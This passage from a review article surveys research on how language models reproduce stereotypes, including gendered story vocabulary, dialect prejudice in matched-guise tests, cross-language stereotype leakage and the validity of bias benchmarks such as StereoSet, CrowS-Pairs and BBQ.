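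The models also reached similar results in different ways. Compared with its texts about daughters, GPT-4.1's texts about sons used about as many agency words but fewer communion words, while Gemma 3 12B's used more agency words and about as many communion words. A single score for the balance between agency and communion would hide this difference.

Three reviewers then judged which story in each of 50 pairs put more emphasis on agency, communion and other themes. The word counts matched their judgements fairly well for communion (a rank correlation of 0.67), but the correlation for agency was only 0.25, which is too weak to rule out chance in a sample of this size. The study therefore provides good evidence that the vocabulary differs, but does not establish that the heroes of stories for boys do more. The counts also include words about every character, and the hero's gender may differ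 from the child's.

Models can also address some audiences more confidently than others. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote climate messages for different audiences. All three used more certain language for men, with more words like "will" and "must" and fewer like "might" and "perhaps". Differences in high-agency verbs and commands were less consistent.

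### Detecting the linguistic signs of a stereotype

The methods so far compare many texts. Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, instead examine single sentences. The researchers, from Fraunhofer IAIS and the Lamarr Institute in Germany, based their scheme on a theory of how people pass on stereotypes through language. It first checks whether a sentence mentions a social group or one of its members and says something about them. It then looks for these signs:

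| Feature | Stronger sign of a stereotype | Weaker sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who the label refers to | The whole group ("women") | One person ("the girl") |
| Form of the label | Noun ("Asians") | Adjective ("he is black") |
| Tone of the label | Negative or positive | Neutral |
| Type of information | Lasting trait | Behaviour in one situation |
| Wording | Abstract ("she is aggressive") | Concrete ("she kicks him") |
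| Explanation | None | A reason for the behaviour |
| Signal words | Words meaning "typical" | Words meaning "exceptional" |

Explanations matter because people rarely explain what they expect. Someone who writes "She repaired the engine because her father was a mechanic" may be surprised that a woman can repair an engine.

Two people applied the scheme to 100 stereotyped sentences about race or gender from CrowS-Pairs, the older collection written by crowd workers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.96, where 0 means that two coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means that they always agree. Agreement was lowest, at 0.93, for the distinction between abstract and concrete wording.

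The researchers then gave five language models the definitions and nine worked examples and had them code the same sentences. On average, GPT-4 matched the human codes 83% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 81%, while the smaller models did worse. The models recognised labels and their grammatical form well, but they had trouble with abstract wording because they did not base their coding on the verbs and adjectives alone. They also often coded the tone of the whole sentence instead of the label, so they might code "women" as negative in a hostile sentence.

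Görge and colleagues combined the signs into one score using an earlier study in which people had ranked the sentences by how strongly they stereotype. The score gives the most weight to references to a whole group. On 483 new sentences, the automatic score differed from the human one by 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original sample, most scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and errors tend to be small when scores vary so little.

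The score is designed to ignore what a sentence claims. A sentence calling Black people thieves and one saying they seldom go into nature both scored 0.629 because their grammar is the same. A true and harmless sentence such as "Women live longer than men" also attributes a lasting trait to a whole group. The researchers tested the scheme only on stereotyped sentences, so it is unclear how well it would separate these from ordinary ones in a model's stories.

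### Biographies of people with Jewish names

A set of traits can form a stereotype even if each trait is harmless by itself. In *From Myth to Model*, published in *American Psychologist* in 2026, Gal Gutman of Ben-Gurion University and Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University studied such a combination in biographies written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model first produced 126 Jewish and 126 non-Jewish American names. According to Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026), the model then invented a home, a job, values, three good traits and three bad traits for each person, and wrote a biography of about 100 words.

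The researchers removed the names and all references to religion before having the characters rated. Characters who originally had Jewish names seemed more competent, privileged, dominant, self-controlled and obsessive, but less likable and less community-oriented. The stereotype content model associates high competence and low warmth with envy, and the combination resembles old antisemitic ideas about cold and powerful Jews.

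The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says* reports that GPT-4 Turbo rated biographies it had written, and that DeepSeek and 378 people rated them too. The people saw the same pattern. Their ratings are a useful check because GPT-4 Turbo might have responded to hidden cues in its own text that human readers would miss. The researchers also replicated the findings with other models, including Mistral.

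The cause of the higher competence ratings is less certain. In the university's two sample biographies, Zachary Oppenheimer is an ambitious financial analyst, while Curtis Stewart "brings history to life". Readers may have rated the jobs as much as the personalities. Researchers could check this by giving characters in both groups the same jobs. American Jews also have more years of education on average than other Americans, so population statistics might explain part of the difference in competence and privilege, but they would not explain why the characters are less likable.

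The researchers also had models match the two personality profiles to fictional characters. According to Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, the models matched the profile from the Jewish names to Sherlock Holmes, Walter White and Hannibal Lecter, and the other to Charlie Brown, Bilbo Baggins and Marge Simpson. This illustrates the contrast but adds little independent evidence, since the models were working from a summary of the traits already found. The researchers then told three models that they were studying prejudice and asked which social groups people associate with such traits, and all three named Jews. That prompt invites a model to recall a known stereotype, so the ratings by people are much stronger evidence.

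### Close reading and automatic coding

Researchers can also read the texts and look for patterns that a word list would miss. McKenna and Tshuma (2026) did this on a small scale with 112 story prompts for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, and described the results in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, an opinion article in the South African *Daily Maverick*. They found that men in the stories had plans, ambitions and futures, while women had emotions, relationships and caring roles.

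The contrast between plans and feelings is a useful observation because neither an agency rate nor a tone score would detect it directly. But 112 prompts are too few to estimate how common the pattern is in each chatbot. Names like ChatGPT and Copilot also cover several models, so the result is hard to attribute to a particular one. To test for the pattern, researchers could define "has a plan for the future" precisely, have several people code stories without knowing the characters' gender, and then automate the coding.

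The studies in this section that checked their coding suggest that people agree more easily about grammar than about the overall impression of a story:

| Study | What people coded | Agreement between people | Agreement of automatic methods with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Görge and colleagues | Linguistic signs in 100 sentences | Kappa 0.96 | 81% (Llama 3.3 70B), 83% (GPT-4) |
| Su and colleagues | Roles in 100 stories | 93% | 95% (GPT-4o) |
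| Muthukumarana and colleagues | Agency, communion, ability and family in 50 pairs of stories | Alpha 0.76 to 0.80 | Correlation 0.04 to 0.67 (word counts) |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because a percentage of correct labels and a correlation measure different things. A language model that judged the same 50 pairs also agreed poorly with the reviewers, so it is unclear how reliable model judges are in general.

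Close reading is also better for recognising irony and identifying whose point of view a story takes. Görge and colleagues left irony out of their scheme, although the underlying theory includes it, because they wanted signs that coders could judge objectively. But close reading is slow, and at two minutes per story, one person would need about 2,100 hours to read the 62,873 bedtime stories once.

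Automatic coding is much faster, but its errors affect the results. Suppose a program sorts characters into leaders and others, and its error rate is the same for men and women and for both labels. If it is right 95% of the time, a true gap of 10 percentage points between the shares of men and women who are leaders will appear as 9 points. At 81% accuracy, it will appear as about 6.

Errors that depend on the group can instead produce a gap where none exists. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models on 39 coding tasks and found that 18 rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. A researcher who used one of these models to code stories could mistake the coding model's bias for bias in the stories. Removing names before coding, as Gutman and Gilead did, reduces this risk,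 though a job or neighbourhood may still reveal the group.

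## How dialect and prompt language change the output

Even after researchers remove the names from a text, clues in its wording, such as dialect, can reveal which group the writer belongs to. Linguists found a way to isolate the effect of dialect on listeners long before language models existed.

### The matched-guise test

Around 1960, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues recorded bilingual people reading the same passage in English and in French. Listeners thought they were hearing different people and rated each voice on traits such as intelligence and kindness. Because the speaker and the content were the same, any difference in the ratings had to come from the listeners' attitudes to the languages. Linguists call this the matched-guise test because each speaker appears in two guises.

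Later researchers applied the test to African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that is associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. In one experiment, people judged a Black speaker giving an alibi as less trustworthy and more criminal when the speaker used this dialect instead of standard American English.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test to language models by replacing the recordings with tweets. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version begins "I am so happy". (In African American English, this "be" marks something that happens regularly.) The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The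 score for an adjective is:

q = average over all pairs of log(probability after the dialect version / probability after the standard version)

Suppose "intelligent" has a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.4% after the standard one. The ratio is 0.5, and its natural logarithm is −0.69. If two other pairs give ratios of 0.8 and 1.25, their logarithms are −0.22 and 0.22, and the average of all three is −0.23. This means "intelligent" is typically about 21% less likely after the dialect version. A positive score means the dialect makes the adjective more likely, and 0 means it makes no difference.

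The researchers used 2,019 tweets, each paired with a translation into the standard variety. They also compared 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety. This comparison is more realistic, because people such as job applicants don't all write about the same things, but it mixes the effect of dialect with that of topic. When a company doesn't disclose its model's probabilities, researchers can ask the model for an adjective and compare how often it chooses a given adjective for each variety.

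### What older models associated with African American English

Hofmann and his co-authors tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier. They took their adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. The table shows the five adjectives that two of the models associated most strongly with African Americans when the prompt named the group, and with the writers of the tweets when it did not:

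| Clue in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| Dialect | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The models' associations with the dialect were closest to the human answers from 1933. They were even more negative than those answers, partly because people in 1933 had also chosen "musical" and "religious". But the people in 1933 were describing a named group, while the models were describing the writers of particular tweets, so it would be fairer to compare the models with people today rating the same tweets.

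Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, improved only what the models wrote about the named group. The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had this training, and scored the top five adjectives from each for favourability on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for the named group. For the dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger models also showed weaker stereotypes about the named group but stronger ones about the dialect.

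The researchers then had the models match the writers to jobs. The jobs most strongly associated with standard English included psychologist, professor and economist, while those most strongly associated with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard. Across the jobs with a known prestige rating, the strength of the association explained about 19% of the variation in prestige.

In two imaginary trials, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the defendants who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of the others. A real court would require other evidence, which the researchers left out to isolate the effect of dialect. The results therefore show that dialect can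 influence a decision, but not how large the effect would be in a real case.

These percentages also combine the translated and the unrelated tweets. An earlier and longer version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), reports separate results for each in a similar test. The models had to decide whether the writer had a high or a low IQ. They chose "low" more often for the dialect, by 4.7 percentage points with translated tweets and by 10.8 points with unrelated ones. More than half of the larger gap in that test may therefore come from what people wrote about rather than from the dialect.

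### Dialect, rare text and informal text

The results might have little to do with African Americans, because a model could be reacting to unfamiliar or sloppy writing. Dialect sentences are rarer than standard ones in the training text and often look more casual. To check this, the researchers measured stereotype strength, which is the average q for the adjectives that people chose for African Americans in 1933 minus the average q for the other adjectives. A strength of 0.1 means the dialect makes the stereotypical adjectives about 10% more likely relative to the others. They ran these checks only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

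| Text compared with standard English | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 0.097 |
| Standard tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
| Stories in African American English | 0.029 |
| Stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories in Indian English | 0.006 |
| Phrases with "finna" ("going to" in African American English) | 0.070 |
| Phrases with "fixin to" (the same in Southern dialects) | 0.033 |
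| Phrases like "he am going" | −0.005 |

The random errors are good evidence against rarity as the main cause of the stereotypes. Text with these errors was much harder for the models to predict than the dialect, but the stereotypes it produced were only half as strong. Even those may have appeared because random errors sometimes delete an "is" or a letter, which makes the text resemble African American English. The mistake in "he am going" does not occur in the dialect, and it did not produce the stereotypes.

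Informality is harder to rule out because crowd workers may have made the tweets more formal as they translated them, so the researchers also tested single features. "She finna help" and "she's gonna help" are both casual, so a difference between them probably comes from the dialect. Spelling "walking" as "walkin" had a strength of 0.049, but this could reflect informality because people write this way in many kinds of casual English.

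There is weaker evidence that the models were biased against African American English in particular rather than against dialects in general. RoBERTa's score for the stories was almost the same in African American English (0.053) as in Indian English (0.046). T5's score was too small to distinguish from zero in any of the three dialects.

### Newer models

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, repeated the test on three newer models with 15 pairs of sentences and eight tasks, such as choosing adjectives, jobs and names for the writer. In this table, the first number in each cell is for standard English and the second is for African American English, both out of 15:

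| Answer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lazy" is one of the writer's traits | 3, 10 | 10, 14 | 3, 8 |
| The writer is a janitor, not a software engineer | 8, 14 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| The writer can be trusted with an important task | 4, 3 | 11, 7 | 8, 4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's rate for "lazy" rose from 20% to 67%. It also gave the dialect writers names like Deshawn and Jamal, which suggests that it inferred their race. But Llama 3.2 called the dialect writers "brilliant" more often than the others (13 times against 10), so not every answer was less favourable.

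With 15 pairs, even large differences are uncertain. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as Claude Haiku 4.5's for janitors would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, which is weak evidence in a study with two dozen combinations of model and task. The pairs also vary in how much they change. One changes "I am exhausted" to "I be tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word, and another only changes "doing" to "doin" in a sentence that contains "ain't" in both versions.

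The researchers also tried to reduce the bias. They told the model to be an unbiased analyst, told it to reason step by step about whether it was judging content or dialect, or used a multi-agent system, in which one model answers, a second criticises the answer and a third revises it. Another language model then rated each answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for the dialect:

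| Model | No instruction | Unbiased role | Step-by-step reasoning | Multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The multi-agent system had the smallest gap for all three models. Reasoning made Llama 3.2 worse, raising the number of dialect writers it called janitors from 3 to 7. The ratings come from a language model that may have its own biases, and the researchers did not compare them with human ratings. A gap can also shrink because a model declines to answer, as Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes did when it reasoned first.

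In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rated the tweets in all 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. When given one tweet at a time, the models rated the dialect less favourably on nearly every trait. For articulateness, the average gap was 0.59 to 0.69 times the standard deviation of the differences between paired tweets.

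The gaps were mostly larger when the models were given both versions together, as they might be when ranking job applications or essays. In DeepSeek-V3, the gaps grew by about half on average. Bai and colleagues had similarly found, in a test using names, that GPT-4 was much less biased when it judged one person at a time. But side-by-side comparison did not consistently increase bias in the other Llama models that Kondapally and her co-authors tested.

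They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model then rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for half of the traits but grew for others, including intelligence. When it rated tweets side by side, the gap grew for eight of the 12 traits.

### German dialects

Dialect bias extends beyond the United States and beyond race. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. They had GPT-4o translate the articles into standard German and a native speaker correct the translations. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

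The first task was the word test that Bai and colleagues developed, with ten adjectives and two writers instead of two groups. GPT-5 Mini scored the maximum of 1 for education, meaning it assigned every word like "illiterate" to the dialect writer and every word like "scholarly" to the other writer.

In the second task, the model wrote a profile of each writer and then decided, for example, who should apply to be a psychiatrist and who a farmworker. Each stereotypical decision counts as 1 and each opposite decision as −1, so GPT-5 Mini's score of 0.91 for education means that about 95% of its decisions there followed the stereotype. The larger model in a family was usually more biased than the smaller one, as Hofmann and colleagues had also found.

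German surveys show that people consider some dialects friendlier than standard German. The models' decisions matched this view, for example by pairing the dialect writer with a chatty colleague. But in most of the significant word-test results for this trait, the models linked the dialect writer with "unfriendly". A word test alone would have been misleading about the models' decisions.

The researchers also replaced the articles with a plain label, such as "writes in Bavarian dialect". In the decision task, the two versions differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced more bias in 88% of these. By contrast, GPT-4 wrote only good things about African Americans in the earlier study when the prompt named them. The reason may be that this prompt named a race, since Bui and colleagues point out that developers work on racism and sexism while largely overlooking dialect.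 Kondapally and her co-authors' results fit this explanation, because naming the dialect also widened the gap when DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model compared tweets side by side.

Random errors in the standard text again produced less bias than dialect did, for every trait except friendliness. However, both tasks forced the model to treat the writers differently, because it could not answer that both were equally educated. Some associations also have a factual basis, because German dialects are more common in the countryside. These dialects are mostly spoken and rarely written, so an encyclopedia article in Bavarian is unusual, and its author may well be a language enthusiast. In the profiles, the words that marked dialect writers included "linguist".

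### Stereotypes that move between languages

Changing the language of the whole prompt can also change the stereotypes in the output, as it did in *StereoTales*. A multilingual model might learn each language's stereotypes from texts in that language. But it uses the same parameters for all its languages, so a stereotype learned from Russian texts could also appear in its English answers.

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, call this stereotype leakage. They asked people in the United States, Russia, China and India to rate how their society sees 30 groups, such as immigrants and housewives, on 16 scales like "poor" to "wealthy". Of the 286 participants, 151 passed the quality checks. The researchers then measured the same associations in three older models, mBERT, mT5 and GPT-3.5. They asked GPT-3.5,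 for example, to choose which of two traits should be the theme of a story about a group.

For each language, they fitted this equation:

model's score = a₁ × American ratings + a₂ × Russian ratings + a₃ × Chinese ratings + a₄ × Indian ratings + b × score of a model trained only on this language + constant

The coefficients a₁ to a₄ measure how much the model's score rises with each country's ratings when the other terms stay the same. If the model answers in Hindi and the coefficient for the American ratings is clearly above zero, the researchers count this as leakage from English to Hindi.

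Stereotypes leaked from one language into another in seven of the 12 possible cases in GPT-3.5, three in mBERT and two in mT5. Only one or two of the 36 tests would be expected to show leakage by chance. In GPT-3.5, English stereotypes leaked into all three other languages, but English answers also reflected Russian and Indian stereotypes. In Hindi, for instance, GPT-3.5 associated feminists with being cold and egoistic, although the Indian participants considered them warm. In English, it described Russian paratroopers as confident and threatening, even though none of the 34 American participants knew the group well enough to rate it.

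The effects were small, with coefficients of about 0.02 in GPT-3.5 for the strongest leaks, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for the single-language model. They also do not prove that the stereotypes came from texts in the other language. Proving this would require retraining GPT-3.5 without, for example, Russian, which was not feasible. The single-language models were all versions of BERT, a much older and simpler design, and may have missed stereotypes that GPT-3.5 learned from texts in the target language itself. The equation could wrongly attribute these to another country whose people hold similar views. The stereotypes may also have spread between people before GPT-3.5 learned them, since about 39% of the participants outside the United States used American social media.

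### Separating language from culture

A model's French stories may differ from its English ones in how they portray people, or only in grammar and names. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, tried to separate these two kinds of difference in 89,253 texts by 12 models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models wrote stories and news items about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese, or chose a gender for each occupation from a list. Three of the models did not produce French texts.

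The researchers used two scores. The stereotype score is the share of characters with the gender people expect in their occupation minus the share with the other gender. If 40 of 50 nurses are women and 10 are men, the stereotype score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The balance score is the share of women minus the share of men, whatever the occupation.

In English, the stereotype score was 0.5 to 0.8 when the models chose from a list, 0.1 to 0.4 in stories and about 0 in news items. The people in the news items were still mostly women, with a balance score above 0.6. A model that makes everyone a woman gets a stereotype score close to 0 because it matches the stereotype for nurses but contradicts it for surgeons. In French, the main characters of stories were mostly men, with balance scores below −0.4. In Chinese, the stereotype scores were between 0.2 and 0.7 and depended much less on the task. Results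 from one language and format therefore don't reliably predict results in others.

To measure how differently the texts portrayed women and men, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the main character's gender, first from the full text and then with names and words like "she" deleted. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that, given a random text about a woman and a random text about a man, it rates the first as more likely to be about a woman. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

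| Texts | Full text | Without names and gender words |
|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.999 | 0.634 |
| English news | 1.000 | 0.771 |
| French stories | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| French news | 0.997 | 0.960 |
| Chinese stories | 0.994 | 0.674 |
| Chinese news | 0.988 | 0.646 |

The French figures probably reflect grammar rather than a complete difference in how the models portray women and men, because many French adjectives and participles have different endings for women and men, and these endings remained in the text. The English and Chinese figures are more informative. They show some difference between women and men after the deletions, but much less than in the full texts.

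The researchers applied the same idea to culture. They collected 4,562 cultural references, such as Thanksgiving, croissants and the abacus, and tested whether a classifier could tell which language each came from. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The classifier was right 99.1% of the time with the original wording, 72.1% after translation into English, and 55.8% after the researchers also replaced names of people, places, festivals and the like with a neutral word. After both changes, the classifier kept about a third of its original advantage over guessing.

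This last figure may be too high, because the English references never went through translation and the classifier could have learned to recognise translated wording. It may also be too low, because Thanksgiving is part of American culture as well as a name, and replacing it removes some of what the researchers wanted to measure.

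## How the measurements are validated

Feng and colleagues' classifier was meant to recognise culture but may have recognised translated wording. Similar doubts apply to association scores, marked words and lifts. Researchers call each of these a measure of bias or stereotyping, and that claim has to be checked. Social scientists have worked on this problem for more than fifty years, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy.

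### From an idea to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier to language models. The scheme separates four levels, which this table illustrates with an invented study of stereotyping in comments on pupils' essays.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | Low expectations, praise for being sweet, guesses about a pupil's home, and anything else that teachers, parents or pupils call stereotyping |
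| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | Comments on the same essay contain certain patterns more often when the pupil's name suggests one group than when it suggests another |
| Measurement instrument | The materials and procedures | 50 essays, 40 names, five wordings of the request, coding rules, two trained coders and a formula |
| Measurements | The resulting numbers | 0.9 patterns per comment for one group and 0.6 for the other |

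The definition at the second level has to list the patterns and state how they combine. In this study, there could be three patterns: the comment praises the pupil's character instead of the writing, it corrects only the spelling of an essay with a weak argument, or it mentions a culture that the essay does not. Adding up the three counts gives a needless remark about culture the same weight as missing advice about the argument. A researcher who rejects that weighting should report the counts separately.

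Separating the levels helps to show whether a disagreement is about the definition or the instrument. A teacher may object that correcting only the spelling is sensible when a pupil is new to English. That disputes the definition, so better coders would not settle it. If a coder overlooks half the remarks about culture, the instrument is at fault and the definition can stay the same.

Wallach and her co-authors argue that developers of AI tests often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The definition is then only implicit in computer code and instructions to coders, where teachers and pupils can hardly examine it. If researchers write it down first, teachers and pupils can object before the study begins. Researchers may still revise the definition later if it proves too expensive to apply.

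### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when researchers repeat it or slightly reword it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research with language models, distinguishes three forms. *Test–retest reliability* is how stable the score is when researchers run the same test again. *Parallel-forms reliability* is how stable it is across prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. *Internal consistency* is how much different signs of the same concept occur together. For example, the three patterns in the essay study should occur together if they all come from one tendency to stereotype.

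Language models can fail all three. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas, in which GPT models often reversed their preferences when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". In another study, models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

A reliable measure can still be worthless. A program that counts the word "lovely" in a set of comments gets the same total every time, whether or not the word has anything to do with stereotyping. But an unreliable measure cannot be a good one, and it also hides real relationships. If the errors in two tests are unrelated, then:

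observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second test)

Reliability here runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). Two tests that each have a reliability of 0.6 would correlate at only 0.6 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

### Evidence for validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. No single figure establishes it. Researchers collect several kinds of evidence, of which these four come up most often:

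| Type | Question | Evidence needed | In the essay study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else? | Review by people who know the subject | Teachers and pupils check the list of patterns |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same concept? | Scores from a measure that researchers have already validated | The counts match the judgements of independent expert readers |
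| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other concepts? | Scores for likely confusions | The counts do not merely follow the length or tone of the comments |
| Predictive | Does it predict something outside the test that should depend on the concept? | Separate data on that outcome | Pupils who receive such comments revise their arguments less |

In their own work, Wallach and her co-authors found that a list of demeaning patterns left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational", a pattern that members of the group might notice sooner than a software engineer would. *Designing Psychometric Bias Measures for ChatBots* (2025) requires expert review when writing a test, by at least one specialist in measuring bias and one in language models. Those two specialists could still miss the same gap, so a review should also include people from the groups concerned.

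Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, show why similar concepts need separate measures. They had ten Chinese models, including versions of Qwen, ERNIE and DeepSeek, complete sentences about "we" and "they", and collected 297,600 responses. Most of the models were more positive about "we" and more negative about "they", though many of the differences were modest. Instruction tuning often reduced the gap in tone, but the gap in toxicity was more persistent, so measuring only tone would have overestimated the improvement.

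The researchers measured toxicity as well as tone, partly because a positive sentence can carry a harmful stereotype. They used Perspective API, which defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that might drive people out of a discussion. Polite condescension does not fit that definition, at least on the surface, so the toxicity scores add information about hostility but probably miss many of the flattering stereotypes that an analysis of tone also misses.

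### Faults in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

The best-known criticism of the validity of bias tests is *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), in which Blodgett and colleagues listed the pitfalls in several collections of test sentences. Two of these collections, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, consist largely of sentence pairs in which one version is more stereotyped than the other. *BanStereoSet* (2024), which adapts StereoSet for Bangla, describes five of the pitfalls and counts the sentences that needed correction.

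| Pitfall | Example | Sentences corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The stereotype is harmless or irrelevant | "Dutch people own bicycles" | 47 |
| A belief about a broad group appears as one about a narrower group | A belief about Africans, applied to Ghanaians | 9 |
| The alternative does not oppose the stereotype | "She is emotional" against "She is tall" | 15 |
| The groups or attributes are not comparable | Muslims against teachers | 58 |
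| The sentence is unnatural | "The grandmother was being of forgetfulness" | 35 |

These faults affect what a score means. If a model assigns a higher probability to "She is emotional" than to "She is tall", the reason may be that texts mention emotions more often than height. The result is evidence of a stereotype about women only if the difference changes when "she" is replaced with "he".

The makers of both collections had asked crowd workers to check the sentences. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that workers confirmed 80% of a sample from its own collection and 62% of a sample from StereoSet, and cites this as evidence that CrowS-Pairs is much more reliable. But workers can confirm that a sentence expresses a stereotype without noticing that its counterpart makes a poor comparison.

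Wallach and her co-authors attribute the problem to the missing second level. Both collections defined stereotypes in general terms but didn't explain how to recognise one, so the workers had to use their own ideas, which could contradict each other on questions such as whether a true generalisation counts. Later researchers had to clean the collections before using them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) revised both according to Blodgett and colleagues' guidelines in order to compare them on gender.

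### Do bias tests agree with each other?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) examined convergent and discriminant validity on a much larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed scoring method), 17 for abilities such as reasoning and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias. They analysed 48 of these, after dropping four on which the models scored too much alike and four on which the answer format distorted the scores.

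The researchers ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. Rankings on ability benchmarks were consistently correlated in this way. For those labelled as bias benchmarks, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. A company could therefore make its model look better or worse than a competitor's by choosing a particular benchmark.

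How models ranked depended more on a test's design than on the group it concerned. The benchmarks BBQ and DecodingTrust both include questions about gender and race. Rankings for different groups within one benchmark were more alike than rankings for the same group across benchmarks, which is evidence against treating "gender bias" as one property of a model.

Two tests appeared to measure something other than bias:

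- **BBQ accuracy** correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. A model may wrongly answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.
- **DecodingTrust-Fair** correlated more strongly with knowledge tests, by 0.14, although in the opposite direction. It asks a model to predict from details such as age, race and education whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and penalises differences between groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may therefore score worse.

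The finding about BBQ matters because companies often publish a new model's BBQ accuracy score as their only bias result. A rise in that score may reflect only better reading comprehension.

Correlations between tests can be weak even when the tests are good. Bias may consist of several unrelated tendencies, in which case good tests of each would disagree, and the mistake would be to call them all bias. Noise also lowers correlations, as the formula for reliability shows. Desai and her co-authors did not control for general ability, which could explain part of the link between BBQ and reasoning. Still, their findings held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so the problem is not confined to older models.

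### How much the prompt changes the result

Even a single test can give different results depending on how the question is posed. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured this with 200 stereotyped statements in English about ten categories, such as religion, age, and gender combined with ethnicity. They put every statement into 401 prompt templates and gave the resulting prompts to eight models, which produced 641,600 responses. The models were GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS 20B from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3 70B, and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3, Qwen Plus and Doubao Seed 2 Lite).

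One template asks whether the model agrees with the statement. The other 400 templates belong to 20 conditions, each of which changes one feature of that question. Some conditions change the task, for example by asking the model to complete a sentence. Others attribute the belief to the media or another source, give the model a role such as policy maker, or use an indignant or sceptical tone.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with each statement, using five equivalent wordings such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?". They set the temperature to 0 to minimise random variation. The answer changed with the wording in 274 (17.1%) of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

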